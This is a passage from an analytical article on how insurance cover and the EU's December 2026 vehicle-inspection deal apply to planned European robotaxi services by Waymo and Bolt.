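Waymo's arrangement with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, shows what such cover might include. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) lists fleet insurance, general and product liability, digital claims handling, safety research and vehicle recovery. *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets* (Herger, 2026) describes recovery as something the companies will explore later. Neither account gives a premium or a maximum payout.

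The arrangement prepares for a service that does not yet exist. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for public rides in Munich, after mapping and tests with specialists behind the wheel.

Herger considers liability a solved problem and thinks European debates exaggerate it. He is right that a victim can already get compensation, but dividing the cost afterwards could be hard. Waymo develops its driving system and runs the service, so one insurance programme can cover most of the risk. In the Bolt plan, the fleet's insurer might pay the motorcyclist and then spend years arguing with Lucid and Nvidia over a five-second gap. The partners could avoid much of this dispute by buying joint cover or agreeing on shares in advance.

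Bolt also has less safety evidence to show an insurer than Waymo does. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas. European streets differ, but an insurer can at least start from that record, and no such record exists for a Lucid with Nvidia's software.

Allianz expects autonomous cars to lead to fewer claims, but each to cost more because the technology is expensive to repair. If crashes fell by 80% and the average claim doubled, the total cost of claims would still fall by 60%. An insurer would worry more about one bad update that made hundreds of cars crash in the same week. It might limit its total payout for a single software fault, leaving Bolt to find other cover above that limit or bear the risk itself.

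### The inspection deal of 2 December 2026

The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on vehicle inspections on 2 December. The Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026) describes the deal as an update of the rules on inspection and registration. Both institutions must still formally adopt it before it becomes law, and member states will then have three years to apply it, so it may not affect Bolt's cars before 2030.

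The EU's plan for tighter vehicle inspections seems to change little for driverless cars. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026), inspectors will check driver-assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, and electric and hybrid components. The published details do not include a special test for automated driving systems. Approval rules already require a robotaxi to let inspectors check its warning signals and software integrity.

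Authorities will be able to demand a safety assessment outside the normal schedule when a vehicle has been in a major accident. This would be useful for robotaxis, because a slightly bent bracket can point a sensor in the wrong direction.

The EU's vehicle inspection deal keeps the minimum of one inspection every two years for ordinary cars more than four years old. Road safety group ETSC's *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026) calls the deal the bare minimum. Two years between inspections would be far too long for a car driving 73,000 km a year, but EU law already requires yearly tests for taxis, and countries may demand more. Germany could therefore continue its six-monthly tests for driverless cars.
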